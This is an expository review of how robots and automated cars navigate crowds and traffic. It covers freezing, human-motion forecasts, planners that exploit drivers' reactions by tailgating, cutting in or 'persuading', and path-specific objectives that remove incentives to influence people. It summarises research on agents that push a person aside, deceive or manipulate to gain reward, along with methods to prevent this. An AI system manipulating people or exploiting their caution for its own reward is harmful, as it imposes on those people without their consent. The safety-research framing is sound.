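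*Frozone* claims that robots can avoid freezing without human cooperation in crowds of up to about 1 person per square metre. Above that density, its program switches to a learned policy. The claim is hard to reconcile with the dining hall, where human operators found densities above 0.8 people per square metre extremely difficult. Trials with one pedestrian can't show whether the claim is true, and *Frozone* concedes that its method cannot eliminate freezing entirely unless people cooperate.

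### Whether better forecasts make robots more productive

In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) tested the value of better forecasts with 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Two people at a time built towers of coloured blocks on six small tables around a space 3.5 metres square. A robot drove between the tables at up to 0.3 metres per second. The matching blocks lay on opposite sides, so everyone's paths kept crossing.

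Each pair completed five trials with the same planner but a different forecast each time. One version of the robot ignored people, a second predicted that they would stand still, and a third predicted that they would keep their current velocity. The fourth used a neural network trained on recorded pedestrians, which treated the robot as another member of the group. The fifth used CoHAN, which plans paths for the robot and the people together and assumes that they share the work of avoiding collisions.

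Stratton and colleagues measured each forecast's average distance from people's actual positions over the next 4.8 seconds:

| Forecast | Average error in Michigan | Average error in Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| People stand still | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| People keep their velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Neural network | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

They also recorded how many goals the robot and the people reached per second, how smoothly and directly they moved, and how people rated their workload and discomfort. When the robot's forecasts were more accurate, the people and the team as a whole reached slightly fewer goals per second. People also moved more smoothly, but they didn't report a lower workload or less discomfort.

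The robot that expected people to stand still took the least direct paths and reached the fewest goals, which suggests that a very poor forecast makes a robot too cautious. But the robot that ignored people reached the most goals, and its team productivity exceeded that of both cooperative versions. It left people to keep out of its way, and they felt more discomfort around it than around the robot with the neural network. This shows that a robot can keep moving without any forecast if people are willing to make way, though that is hardly a cure for freezing.

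The link is weak partly because forecasts with the same average error can be wrong in different ways. If a forecast underestimates a person's speed, the robot may calculate that it has time to cross in front and then block the person's way. All the forecasts were also rather poor for such a small room. By comparison, Trautman and Patel cite an average error of only 0.39 metres over 5 seconds for a program that simply extended people's paths in one set of pedestrian recordings. The study therefore doesn't show what an accurate forecast would achieve in a cramped space.

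Its results fit poorly with the cooperative view as well. Stratton and colleagues scored how much the robot and the people each did to avoid an approaching collision, with negative values for moving further into one. In Michigan the robot averaged 0.03 and the people −0.04, while in Toulouse the robot averaged 0.18 and the people 0.02. The Michigan robot weighed under 25 kilograms and the Toulouse robot weighed 227. People in Michigan often ignored the robot and reached around it to place their blocks, so it got stuck near the tables. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the robots' sizes explain the difference, but the sites also differed in other ways.

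### Policies learned in simulated crowds

Some robots navigate without an explicit forecast. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The resulting policy uses a laser scan, the robot's velocity and the position of its goal to choose a new velocity. They tested it in simulations of a corridor, a supermarket and an airport, and counted the robot as frozen if its forward speed stayed below 0.2 metres per second for 10 seconds. A standard navigation system froze in 65%, 82% and 84% of runs, respectively, while the learned policy froze in 17%, 10% and 5%.

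These figures make the learned policy look better than it was, because each run counted as frozen, lost or successful, so a lost run could not also count as frozen. The robot lost track of its position in 63 to 86% of runs because the crowd blocked its view of the walls, and it reached its goal in at most 24%. The standard system turned on the spot when it lost track of its position, so some of its freezing was unrelated to forecasts of people. Fan and colleagues then added a second learned component that sent the robot to places where it could recognise its surroundings. Success rose to between 61% and 68%, and the robot froze in 3%, 12% and 28% of runs, still far less often than the standard system.

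Fan and colleagues say that their policy naturally takes account of coordination between robot and human, although it appears not to model influence. This is possible because training increases the probability of actions that earn more reward than expected. If simulated people step aside when the robot advances, advancing earns more reward, and the policy learns to advance. It has then adapted to people's reactions, even if it contains no model of those reactions.

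A policy trained among simulated people who react to the robot takes the robot's influence into account. It behaves like a planner with a conditional forecast, except that designers have no forecast to inspect. If the simulated people walk on regardless of the robot, the policy has no reactions to learn from. A learned policy's success therefore doesn't show that a robot can avoid freezing while ignoring its influence. To check whether a policy relies on people's reactions, designers could run it among simulated people who react to it and among others who don't, and see whether it does much worse in the second crowd.

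The crowd used in training, including its density, also affects whether a robot freezes or passes too close to people. Trautman and Patel trained a policy called socially aware reinforcement learning in five simulated settings and tested each version on recorded pedestrians. After training with 15 people in a corridor of 3 by 10 metres, the robot's path was more than a quarter longer than the human's in 71% of runs, and almost 24 times as long in the worst case. After training with only 5 people in the same corridor, the robot passed too close to pedestrians and was unsafe in 21% of runs. Giving the 15 people random starting points and destinations reduced the long detours to 18% of runs. The original training setting, a circle 4 metres in radius with 5 people, gave the best results.

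### The 2020 comparison and the limits of replay

Trautman and Patel compared the best version of this policy with their own planners and the dynamic window approach. They used the replay test described earlier, in which a pass closer than 0.21 metres counted as unsafe.

The dynamic window approach and the cooperative model with the crude random search took long detours, which count as freezing by Trautman's broad definition. In the worst case, each took a path about four times as long as the pedestrian's. Both were also often unsafe, and Trautman and Patel suggest that evasive moves in a congested space can force collisions. The learned policy rarely took a long detour, and its paths were slightly shorter than the pedestrians', but it passed too close in 17% of runs. Its nearest pedestrian was 0.4 metres away on average, compared with 1.1 metres for the humans.

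Another version of the cooperative planner assumed that each person would walk in a straight line. It passed too close in 8% of the short crossings and took long detours in 8%, compared with 5% and 1% for the full version. Better forecasts of individuals helped, but even with crude forecasts the cooperative planner did much better than the dynamic window approach. The two planners differ in many other ways, so the gap can't all be attributed to cooperation.

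In a replay, recorded pedestrians follow the same paths whatever the robot does. If the robot edges forward, a real person might slow down, step aside or refuse to move, but a recorded one can't respond. A planner that relies on people's reactions may therefore steer the robot through someone who would have dodged it, while a robot that stands still gets no help from people who would have walked round it. A replay also can't show whether the robot's progress hindered other people.

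Trautman and Patel acknowledge that their recorded pedestrians don't respond to the robot, and they propose using such tests only to rule planners out. That is more cautious than treating a good score as proof, but a bad score can also mislead. The learned policy's developers saw no collisions in simulation, which Trautman and Patel attribute to simulated people who gave way too easily. The recordings have the opposite fault because nobody in them gives way to the robot. Real pedestrians probably fall somewhere between the two, so the policy's true rate of close passes might also fall between those in the two tests.

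### When a gap opens only in response

Researchers who model cooperation can accept most of this evidence. More precise forecasts, less strict safety rules and earlier turns all help a robot use gaps that people would leave anyway, but they don't give it a reason to edge forward when people will make room only if it does.

In the corridor with five people walking abreast, Du Toit and Burdick's method would narrow the forecast for each person, making the planner more certain that the corridor was full. A confidence-aware forecast would also narrow as the five kept walking steadily towards their goal. *Frozone*'s zone would stretch across the whole group, and the robot could not pass behind anyone until the group had gone by. However often these planners replan, nothing in them favours approaching the group to make it part.

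The group may part anyway, because people can see the robot and want to avoid hitting it. This may be why planners with fixed forecasts often work better among real people than the theory suggests.

The delay caused by the missing incentive depends on how often drivers leave gaps unprompted. In the merging example, one driver in twenty left room for a waiting car. A car that only waits would therefore wait for twenty drivers on average, or about a minute if one passes every three seconds. At one driver in two hundred, the average wait is ten minutes. If drivers leave room only for a car that has started to edge in, a car that only waits never merges.

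## Planners that count on people's reactions, and the case against them

Some drivers make room only for a car that has already started to edge in. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that uses these reactions. They point out that a car's movements change what other drivers do whether or not its planner accounts for this.

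### Planning around a driver's best response

The planner treats the other driver as someone with goals of her own, such as keeping her speed and avoiding a crash, who picks the best path for herself given what the car does. A reward function R_H represents these goals. Sadigh and colleagues estimate it by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for rewards that would make people's recorded driving close to optimal. Let x stand for the current positions and speeds, u_R for the car's planned actions and u_H for the driver's. Her predicted response to a plan is

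u_H*(u_R) = arg max R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

and the car chooses the plan that leaves it best off once she has responded:

u_R* = arg max R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

A small change to the plan affects the car's reward R_R in two ways:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is what the car gains if the driver carries on as before. The rest is the influence term, which is what the car gains because she reacts. A fixed forecast sets the influence term to zero, so the planner never changes its path to influence hers. When the term is not zero, the planner has a control incentive over her behaviour.

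This optimisation produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, blocked two lanes so that she would move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. The same calculation produced both an imposition, blocking the lanes, and a courtesy, backing up.

In a user study, the planner appeared able to produce the intended reactions in real people. This supports the claim that drivers respond to the car but doesn't show whether they minded, since a driver who brakes because the car has cut in front of her also counts as a success.

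A poster by Sadigh and colleagues compares the influence-aware planner with one that uses a fixed forecast. The car merges behind a human driver when the planner treats her as a moving obstacle, but ahead of her when it anticipates that she will brake. In a longer account of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report that the influence-aware car was also more efficient. They accept that the older approach is physically safe, but object that it makes the car defensive and hard for others to interpret.

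### Tailgating and persuasion

The 2016 planner assumes that the driver knows the car's whole plan and fits her own around it. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) consider this assumption unrealistic except for very short plans. Three of them, including Sadigh, had worked on the earlier planner.

Their alternative has two levels. The upper level plays out a simplified game between car and driver over the next 5 seconds, in steps of half a second. It works backwards from the end. For each situation s and each action a_R that the car could take, it calculates how much each possible reaction a_H is worth to the driver, Q_H, and assumes that she picks one with probability

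P(a_H | s, a_R) ∝ exp( β · Q_H(s, a_R, a_H) )

Here β measures how reliably she does what is best for her, as it did in Lu and colleagues' forecasts of pedestrians. She reacts to the car's current action, since she cannot see its plan. The lower level plans a precise path for the next half-second. It adds the rewards along that path to the upper level's value for the situation at its end, so the car can accept a small loss now for a better position later.

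Fisac and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-lane highway. They gave the car a target speed slightly above the driver's and a preference for being ahead of her. When the car starts behind her in the same lane, it first closes in, because the game predicts that she will have a reason to change lanes and let it pass. They call this strategy "tailgating". If she moves over, the car overtakes in the lane she has left. Otherwise, it changes lanes and goes round her. A simpler version, which assumed that she would keep to her lane, went round her directly and reached 39.94 metres per second (about 144 kilometres per hour), almost 5 metres per second above its target speed.

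Without the upper level, the car accelerated, then braked and stayed behind the other driver. In a difficult merge, this version passed her but never moved into her lane, while both versions with the upper level merged. In an easy merge, all versions succeeded, and the upper level made the car quicker. The lower level already revised its prediction of the driver as the car's plan changed, so these are not gains over a fixed forecast. The driver was also a computer model that correctly predicted the car's path for the next half-second.

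*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) describes a planner that tries to change what a human driver intends to do. Two simulated cars, one automated and one human-driven, approach an intersection at right angles, each starting about 20 metres from the point where their paths meet. The first to reach a line 6.5 metres before that point has right of way. The human driver is either a leader, who assumes that the other car will yield, or a follower, who prepares for the worst the other car might do. She infers the automated car's role from its movements. If she is leading and it seems to be leading too, she has a set probability of switching to following each time she reconsiders.

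The automated car therefore looks for movements that will convince her that it is leading. It has to keep the chance of coming within 7.5 metres of her below 2%. He and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times:

| Driver starts as | Her true chance of switching | Chance the car assumed | Car crossed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Leader | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
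| Leader | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38.9% |

When the driver started as leader, the car crossed first in 87.8% of runs with the persuasive planner and in none with an earlier planner that did not try to persuade her. The earlier planner started as a follower in those runs, so it was set up to yield, and the difference does not measure the effect of persuasion alone. When it started as leader against a following driver, it crossed first in 97.9% of runs, slightly more often than the persuasive planner. He and colleagues leave comparisons with other planners, and tests with human drivers, to future work.

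So the direct evidence that such planners outperform ones that use fixed forecasts comes from Sadigh and colleagues. The later studies show more about the tactics a planner finds when it can look further ahead or change a driver's mind.

### Using people's caution

One complaint about these planners is that they use people's caution to the car's advantage. A driver gives way because she would rather lose a few seconds than crash, and the car gains those seconds. Her delay affects the car's choice only if the designers include it in the reward.

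In the merging example, suppose the car can tell two kinds of driver apart. Cautious drivers open a gap 98% of the time when it edges in, and bolder ones 85% of the time. Edging in scores 7.8 against a cautious driver and

0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−100) = −6.5

against a bolder one, while waiting scores 1. The car will therefore cut in front of cautious drivers and wait for the others. If a whole fleet uses this planner, the same people will give way again and again, and they may learn to drive more boldly.

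Fisac and colleagues reply that game-theoretic planning does not in itself make a car aggressive. The car's behaviour depends on its reward, and designers can include other people's comfort in that reward or penalise the car for making them manoeuvre abruptly. This is a fair point, but it also means that a planner with a good model of people will be good at exploiting them if its reward counts only the car's own interests. In their own tests, rewarding the car for speed and for being ahead was enough to make tailgating worthwhile.

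In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) used an adjustable "selfishness factor" to set the weight on the other driver's interests. They tested six settings with 21 people on a simulated highway, where a human-driven car and an automated one each had to merge into the other's lane. The choice of setting could shorten merging times for both cars, so the automated car does not have to gain time at the driver's expense.

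Designers can also use influence for a public purpose. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) propose that automated cars rearrange traffic so that the automated cars can drive close together in groups. For example, a car may slow down in front of an impatient driver to get her to change lanes. Lazar and colleagues openly write that such a car can "manipulate" the driver's actions.

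Their formulas also show a limit to what this could achieve. Suppose each vehicle is 5 metres long and keeps 30 metres behind the one ahead, or 10 metres if both are automated. The best arrangement then raises the road's capacity by at most about 21% over an even mixture of vehicles in every lane. Once the vehicles are in suitable lanes, grouping the automated ones within a lane adds at most 6% on a three-lane road. The driver who had to change lanes may share in this benefit, but she has to move before she receives it, and she never agreed to move.

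Researchers have proposed path-specific objectives, which leave out the rewards a car gains by changing people's behaviour, and a courtesy term, which penalises the car for making people worse off. Neither method corrects wrong predictions of people's behaviour.

### When a forecast overestimates compliance

A separate complaint is that the car may expect more cooperation than it will get. Trautman's objection that a conditional forecast makes the robot "obnoxious" and dangerous covers both complaints. The reason, according to a 2010 passage that Trautman and Patel reprint, is that such a forecast assumes the robot can control the crowd, but a real crowd may not comply.

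Fisac and colleagues saw this happen in simulation. When they restored the influence term they had left out of their lower-level planner, the car in the difficult test tried to merge before it had passed the driver, and the two collided. The planner had predicted that she would make way in advance. In another test, a planner that made the same assumption followed a driver who held a constant 24 metres per second. It kept predicting that she would speed up out of its way, so the car had to brake abruptly when she didn't, and it remained behind her. Overestimating how readily people will make way can therefore delay a car as well as cause collisions.

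Forecasts learned from recordings can contain the same error without anyone intending it. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) trains a network to forecast one vehicle's path with another vehicle's future path as an extra input. A planner can then enter its own candidate path and get a forecast of how others will respond. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that this makes the forecast too optimistic.

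The reason is the difference, described earlier, between what tends to follow a move in recordings and what the move causes. If one car accelerated into a junction, the network can infer that the other driver was already yielding. It draws the same inference from an automated car's plan to accelerate, although the other driver has done nothing yet and doesn't know the plan. The network has learned what tends to accompany a path,

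p(f | z, f_R)

while the planner needs to know what would happen if the car imposed that path regardless of what anyone else did. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is

p(f | z, do(f_R))

Tang and colleagues show the difference with two simulated cars heading for the same point from 15 metres away. The human-driven car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5. The car that would arrive first at its current speed has right of way. Initially this is the human-driven car, by more than a second. The robot car then accelerates at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second, which gets it to the meeting point in 1.75 seconds. Ignoring the simulation's random variation, the robot car takes nearly a second to gain right of way. The human starts to yield only then, with about 7 metres to go.

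The conditional forecast predicts that she always yields and starts doing so much earlier, so the cars never collide. In the simulated outcomes, she sometimes doesn't yield at all, and some runs end in a collision.

### Testing for the error in recorded traffic

Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal this error. Recordings contain only paths that drivers chose in response to one another, so a network scores better if it uses one driver's later movements as a clue. Since nobody can react to a movement that hasn't happened, the later part of the robot's path shouldn't affect the forecast for earlier moments. Tang and colleagues tested whether it does.

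Tang and colleagues applied this test to Trajectron++, a forecasting network that accepts a planned path, using a public set of driving recordings. They split 6 seconds of the robot's path into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first 2 seconds. On average, nearly 40% of the improvement in predicted position came from the last two parts, which the other drivers could not yet have seen. When the researchers blocked this information from reaching the forecast, that contribution fell to practically zero.

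The improvement from those later parts was only about a centimetre, so the error hardly matters in most traffic. Tang and colleagues expect it to matter in the small share of scenes where drivers negotiate, which are also the scenes where a planner relies on the forecast most. The leak also distorts comparisons between networks, and a benchmark would have picked the flawed original over the corrected version. On a standard measure of the probability a network assigns to the recorded paths, adding the robot's plan as an input improved the original network's score by 13.4% and the corrected network's by 4.8%.

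Even with that channel closed, drivers still respond to cues that recordings omit, such as another driver's wave. Suppose drivers who wave a car in always leave a gap, and others do so 85% of the time. If 87% of the recorded merges followed a wave, a gap opened in 98% of all the recorded merges. A network that cannot detect waves will learn that the chance of a gap is 98%, but a car that edges in without a wave has only an 85% chance. This network could pass Tang and colleagues' test, because it does not use the car's later movements.

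*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives three conditions under which the distinction stops mattering. The forecast must use the full state of the scene, no unobserved factor may affect both the action and the outcome, and the recordings must cover the relevant actions and situations. Recordings of human merges are unlikely to meet these conditions, if only because few people merge in front of a driver who shows no sign of yielding.

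Designers can at least keep later parts of the car's planned path from leaking into predictions about earlier moments. Tang and colleagues suggest feeding the path into the network one step at a time, or training a joint model of all the vehicles and then imposing the car's path on it. *INTERACT* adapts an existing model that predicts movements step by step, so that the model can take in the car's plan without retraining.

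### How large an error the car can afford

In the merging example, if p is the chance that the driver yields and C is the penalty for a collision, edging in beats waiting only when

p > (1 + C) / (10 + C)

With a penalty of 100 points, this threshold is about 0.918. A car that forecasts 0.98 when the true chance is 0.85 will therefore edge in when it should have waited, and will average −6.5 points. A more realistic penalty of 1,000 points raises the threshold to 0.991, where an error of one percentage point can reverse the decision.

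One safeguard is to trust the model of the driver less, but this can bring back the waiting that the model was supposed to end. In Fisac and colleagues' formula, a lower β means less trust in the model. If yielding is worth 3 points more to the driver than holding her course, she yields with a probability of 95% when β is 1 and 71% when β is 0.3. In their overtaking test, the car passed her when β was 1 and stayed behind when β was below 0.3. The car in He and colleagues' study was similarly sensitive. When it assumed a 95% chance that a leading driver would switch to yielding, its 2% safety limit kept it from trying to persuade her. It let her go first in every run, although she would always have switched.

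A car that can change its mind does better. Suppose it notices nine times out of ten that the driver isn't yielding and pulls back in time, scoring nothing for the attempt. At a true chance of 0.85, edging in now scores

0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 0.1 × (−100) = 7

and the threshold drops from 0.918 to 0.55. He and colleagues' results fit this. Their car replanned as it went and never broke the safety limit, even when it assumed that the driver was certain to switch and the true chance was 0.30. She also had repeated opportunities to switch, and at 0.30 each time she would have done so within five of them 83% of the time. A driver who never switches would have been a harder test.

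Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues make finding out part of the plan. Their car inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go through. It keeps a probability for each kind of driver it might be facing, such as attentive or distracted, and earns a reward for reducing its uncertainty:

r = H(b_t) − H(b_t+1) + λ · r_goal

Here b_t is the set of probabilities at time t, H is their entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty), and λ sets the weight on reaching the goal. If the car starts with even odds and her reaction moves them to nine to one, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. This method worked much better than passive observation.

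Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, apply the idea to a robot that cooks with a person. Pancakes and muffins begin with the same steps, so the robot steers the person towards a point where the recipes diverge and watches what the person does next. It identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than existing methods. This barely inconveniences the person in a kitchen, but a car that probes a driver to guard against overconfidence imposes on them slightly, which invites the complaint about using people.

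### The comparison with human drivers

Defenders answer that people drive like this too. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, which presents work by Sadigh and her colleagues, gives the example of a driver who nudges into a lane, making the cars there slow down. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to all influence, because every car on a busy road affects the others. Even a car that hesitates at a junction makes the drivers behind it brake.

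But the comparison with human drivers only excuses behavior that people accept from one another. Most people would accept a car edging gradually into a lane, but few would let automated cars tailgate just because human drivers do. Automated cars also differ in scale, because a fleet that runs one planner can use the same tactic on every cautious driver it meets.

The comparison with human drivers doesn't answer the complaint about overconfidence. A person who nudges into a lane watches how the driver behind responds and stops if she doesn't slow down. People's success at this isn't evidence that a particular automated car predicts reactions accurately. Drivers may also treat an automated car differently from one driven by a person. They could give it more room because they distrust it, or less because they expect it to brake, and we can't tell which from recordings of people merging in front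 of other people.

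## Does removing the incentive to influence people bring freezing back?

Designers who object to tailgating, or to cutting in front of cautious drivers, could list such tactics and penalise each one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a method for cases where nobody can write a complete list. It removes an agent's incentive to influence a chosen part of the world in any way. Their main example is a program that recommends articles and can earn more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. They don't discuss freezing, but if designers use the method to protect the movements of people near a robot, the robot will have a fixed forecast of those movements, which Trautman and Krause blamed for freezing.

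### Scoring actions as if they left people unchanged

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. A state is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that designers can't easily specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that an agent that sets out to change it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because designers may be unable to rank them or may think it wrong to try. The bandwidth the recommender uses is not delicate, since designers may know exactly how they want to price it.

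An agent can have a control incentive over Z when its action affects Z and Z affects its reward. In a diagram of causes and effects, this appears as a path of arrows from the action through Z to the reward. Leaving Z out of the reward doesn't necessarily break the path, because Z may affect other things that the reward counts. If users' tastes determine what they click on, a program rewarded only for clicks can still gain by changing their tastes.

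A path-specific objective breaks the path between the action and Z. Designers choose a default action ā and estimate how Z would develop after it. They then score each candidate action a with the delicate state set to that estimate:

score(a) = U(π, a, Z_ā)

Here U is the total reward, π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and Z_ā is the delicate state under the default. An ordinary planner would use Z_a, the delicate state that results from the candidate action. The agent's actions still affect the real Z, but the agent's score doesn't include the benefit of that effect.

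Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary planner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Suppose instead that the person's position is delicate and the score is calculated as if it never changes. The short path scores nothing, because in that calculation the person still blocks it after the push, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1 point.

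The agent still responds to the person's actual position. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent plans from there and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then took the short path. It averaged 1.43 points. When pushing carried an 11-point penalty, it averaged 0.9 and the ordinary planner averaged −1.

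The designers intended the agent to give up 9 points here, but pushing is the only action in the example that moves the person. Suppose the agent could also say "excuse me" and the person would gladly step aside. The score would still be calculated as if the person stayed in place, so asking would earn no more than pushing. If the long path were closed too, no action would score above zero, and the agent would have no reason to ask.

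Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the delicate state under the default. The last column of the following table applies them to a driver in a lane that an automated car is trying to enter.

| Estimate | How it works | For the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate a trusted policy in place of the agent's own | Simulate her next to a car that waits |
| State baseline | Apply a rule for how the delicate state usually changes | Assume that she holds her speed |
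| Fixed state | Keep the delicate state at its present value | Assume that her position stays the same |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. A fixed state makes sense only if the delicate state changes little, which is rarely true of a driver's position. These estimates must not depend on the action being scored, because that would restore the control incentive.

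### When people's movements are the delicate state

Robots already use some of these estimates. Assuming that a driver holds her speed is a constant-velocity forecast. According to *INTERACT*, the planners that score best on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, among those that reason about other vehicles, still rely on this forecast. One of the robots in Stratton and colleagues' experiment assumed that people would stand still. These planners have no incentive to change how people move, although their designers were not trying to protect anyone from influence.

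This connection holds for any default. The argument is an inference from Farquhar and colleagues' formula, not a result that they published. As before, let f stand for people's future paths, f_R for the robot's candidate path and z for the observations so far, and write f̄_R for the robot's default path. If people's paths are the delicate state, the expected cost of a candidate is

J(f_R | z) = ∫ c(f_R, f) p(f | z, do(f̄_R)) df

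The forecast p depends on the default path but not on the candidate path, so it is the same for every candidate. Removing the planner's incentive to control people's movements also means it can no longer compare how people would react to different paths, because the incentive and the comparison both depend on the link between the robot's actions and people's movements.

In the merging example, if the default is to wait, edging in scores −94.5, so the car waits, as it did with an ordinary fixed forecast. The robot facing five people abreast is also stuck, because they would not have parted for a robot that stood still.

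Removing the incentive therefore brings freezing back when people's movements are delicate and the default is to wait. This happens more often in crowded surroundings. On a quiet road where 97% of drivers leave enough room anyway, edging in scores 9.7 − 3 = 6.7, so the car merges. In denser traffic, more of the usable gaps open only in response to the car, and the planner cannot count on those.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) is the closest published test, and it used two small games. In the first, a player who is either strong or weak can bluff by defending its position, which deters an opponent from attacking. With a path-specific objective, the player stopped bluffing and learned the best honest policy.

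In the second game, one player sees a number and sends a signal to another, who bets on the number. The first player usually scores when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it can score more by misleading the other. It can score only by influencing the bet. With a path-specific objective, every signal was equally good, so the first player learned nothing. A robot in a dense crowd is in a similar position if every way through depends on people making room. But the game is much simpler than a crowd. Each player moves only once, and the result follows directly from the game's design.

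Sahbane and colleagues note that the method stops an agent from teaching, persuading or coordinating as well as from deceiving. On the road, the car would get no reward for using its indicator to get a driver to make room, so designers would have to program signalling separately. Sahbane and colleagues also tried shielding, which checks a new policy for deception before the agent adopts it. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. It is more selective, but it requires a definition of the unwanted influence and a safe policy to start from.

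### Using real reactions for safety only

A planner that scores its actions as if people will move as they do by default can also take too much risk. Suppose a driver leaves a gap 95% of the time when the car waits, but speeds up to close it half the time when the car edges in. Edging in is worth 10 if the gap stays open and −100 if the driver closes it. With waiting as the default, the planner scores edging in at 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so the car edges in. The actual expected value is 5 − 50 = −45, because edging in makes the driver more likely to close the gap.

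Designers could fix this by calculating the risk of collision from people's real reactions and calculating progress from their default movements. Path-specific objectives allow this because designers can choose which causal links to cut. The score for this driver drops to 9.5 − 50 = −40.5, so the car waits.

In the original merge, the driver opens a gap 5% of the time by default and 98% of the time when the car edges in. The mixed score is

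0.05 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 0.5 − 2 = −1.5

This is still below the 1 point for waiting, so the car remains stuck, though it is safer than with the pure version. The planner now predicts that a collision is unlikely, but it gets credit only for gaps that would have opened anyway. Even if the driver were certain to yield, edging in would score 0.5.

The mixed score would help in moderate traffic. With a 2% collision risk, the car merges once more than 30% of drivers leave room unprompted, whereas a planner with a pure fixed forecast merges only above about 92%. But the mixed score also restores part of the control incentive. If a sharper move made the driver yield more reliably and cut the collision risk to 0.5%, the score would rise from −1.5 to 0. Making her brake would again raise the planner's score, but only because it prevents a collision.

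A car with the pure objective may also start moving for a reason unrelated to influencing the driver. Suppose it earns 0.1 points for moving 30 centimetres closer to the next lane, and that this is safe even if the driver holds her course. If she slows down when the car moves over, its next forecast takes that into account, as any fixed forecast would. Farquhar and colleagues accept such side effects, because their method removes the incentive to influence people, not the influence itself. But if designers added the 0.1 points to produce this reaction, they would be building the influence into the objective themselves.

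### Protecting beliefs and preferences instead

Farquhar and colleagues' own definition gives designers a reason not to treat a driver's movements as delicate, because they are manipulable but not especially subtle. Designers can measure how hard she brakes or how long she waits, and penalize both. Farquhar and colleagues say that a penalty for barging would be enough in their ice-cream example, which they kept simple to show how the method works. It is much harder to specify a reward for a driver's lasting expectations of automated cars or her willingness to assert herself.

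If only those lasting beliefs and preferences are delicate, the planner can still predict that the driver will yield, so edging in is still worth 7.8 points and the car merges. But the planner no longer benefits from training drivers to give way. Suppose a fleet could drive aggressively for a month, accepting worse results in the meantime, until local drivers learned to make room for it. The path-specific objective would score later merges using the expectations drivers would have had without that month of aggressive driving, so the fleet would have nothing to gain from it.

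Repeated encounters change how people respond. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), 20 people drove a simulated car alongside an automated one, 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. All three control methods influenced them at first, but over time only one could still get them to slow down on the highway or let the automated car cross first at the intersection. To maintain its influence, a planner may therefore have to consider what people learn from each encounter. Treating people's lasting beliefs as delicate would remove the planner's incentive to shape them.

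This doesn't answer the complaint that the car uses people's caution, since it can still cut in front of cautious drivers and wait for bolder ones.

Designers also have to decide which beliefs count as lasting. In He and colleagues' simulated intersection, the automated car gets to cross first by convincing the driver that it won't yield. If her belief about the car's intentions is delicate, the car gains nothing by convincing her. But a driver who makes room for a merging car also does so because she believes it is coming in. If designers protect that belief too, the planner can no longer predict that she will yield, and the car is stuck again. To keep the car moving, they would have to protect the beliefs she takes into later encounters but not what she concludes during this one.

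A short planning horizon is another way to separate immediate reactions from lasting ones. *MONA* (2025) applies the same test for control incentives to an agent that optimises one step at a time and relies on an overseer's approval for longer-term guidance. The agent has a control incentive over the next state but not over later ones. For a car, the effect would depend on the length of a step. The planner could count on the driver braking within a five-second step. If the step lasted half a second, most of her reaction would come after it ended, so the car would edge in only if the overseer's approval made this worthwhile.

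A short horizon leaves some harmful influence in place. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click immediately but loses the user's trust later. Only a system with a longer horizon would take that loss into account. Similarly, cutting in front of a cautious driver brings an immediate benefit, while the resentment it causes may affect the fleet much later.

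### Choosing a default other than waiting

Waiting isn't always a safe default either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, examine related methods that penalise an agent for making the world different from how it would have been under a default. They note that doing nothing may be safe for a cleaning robot but is likely to cause a crash for an agent driving on a highway. They consider designing safe defaults for continuous control an open problem.

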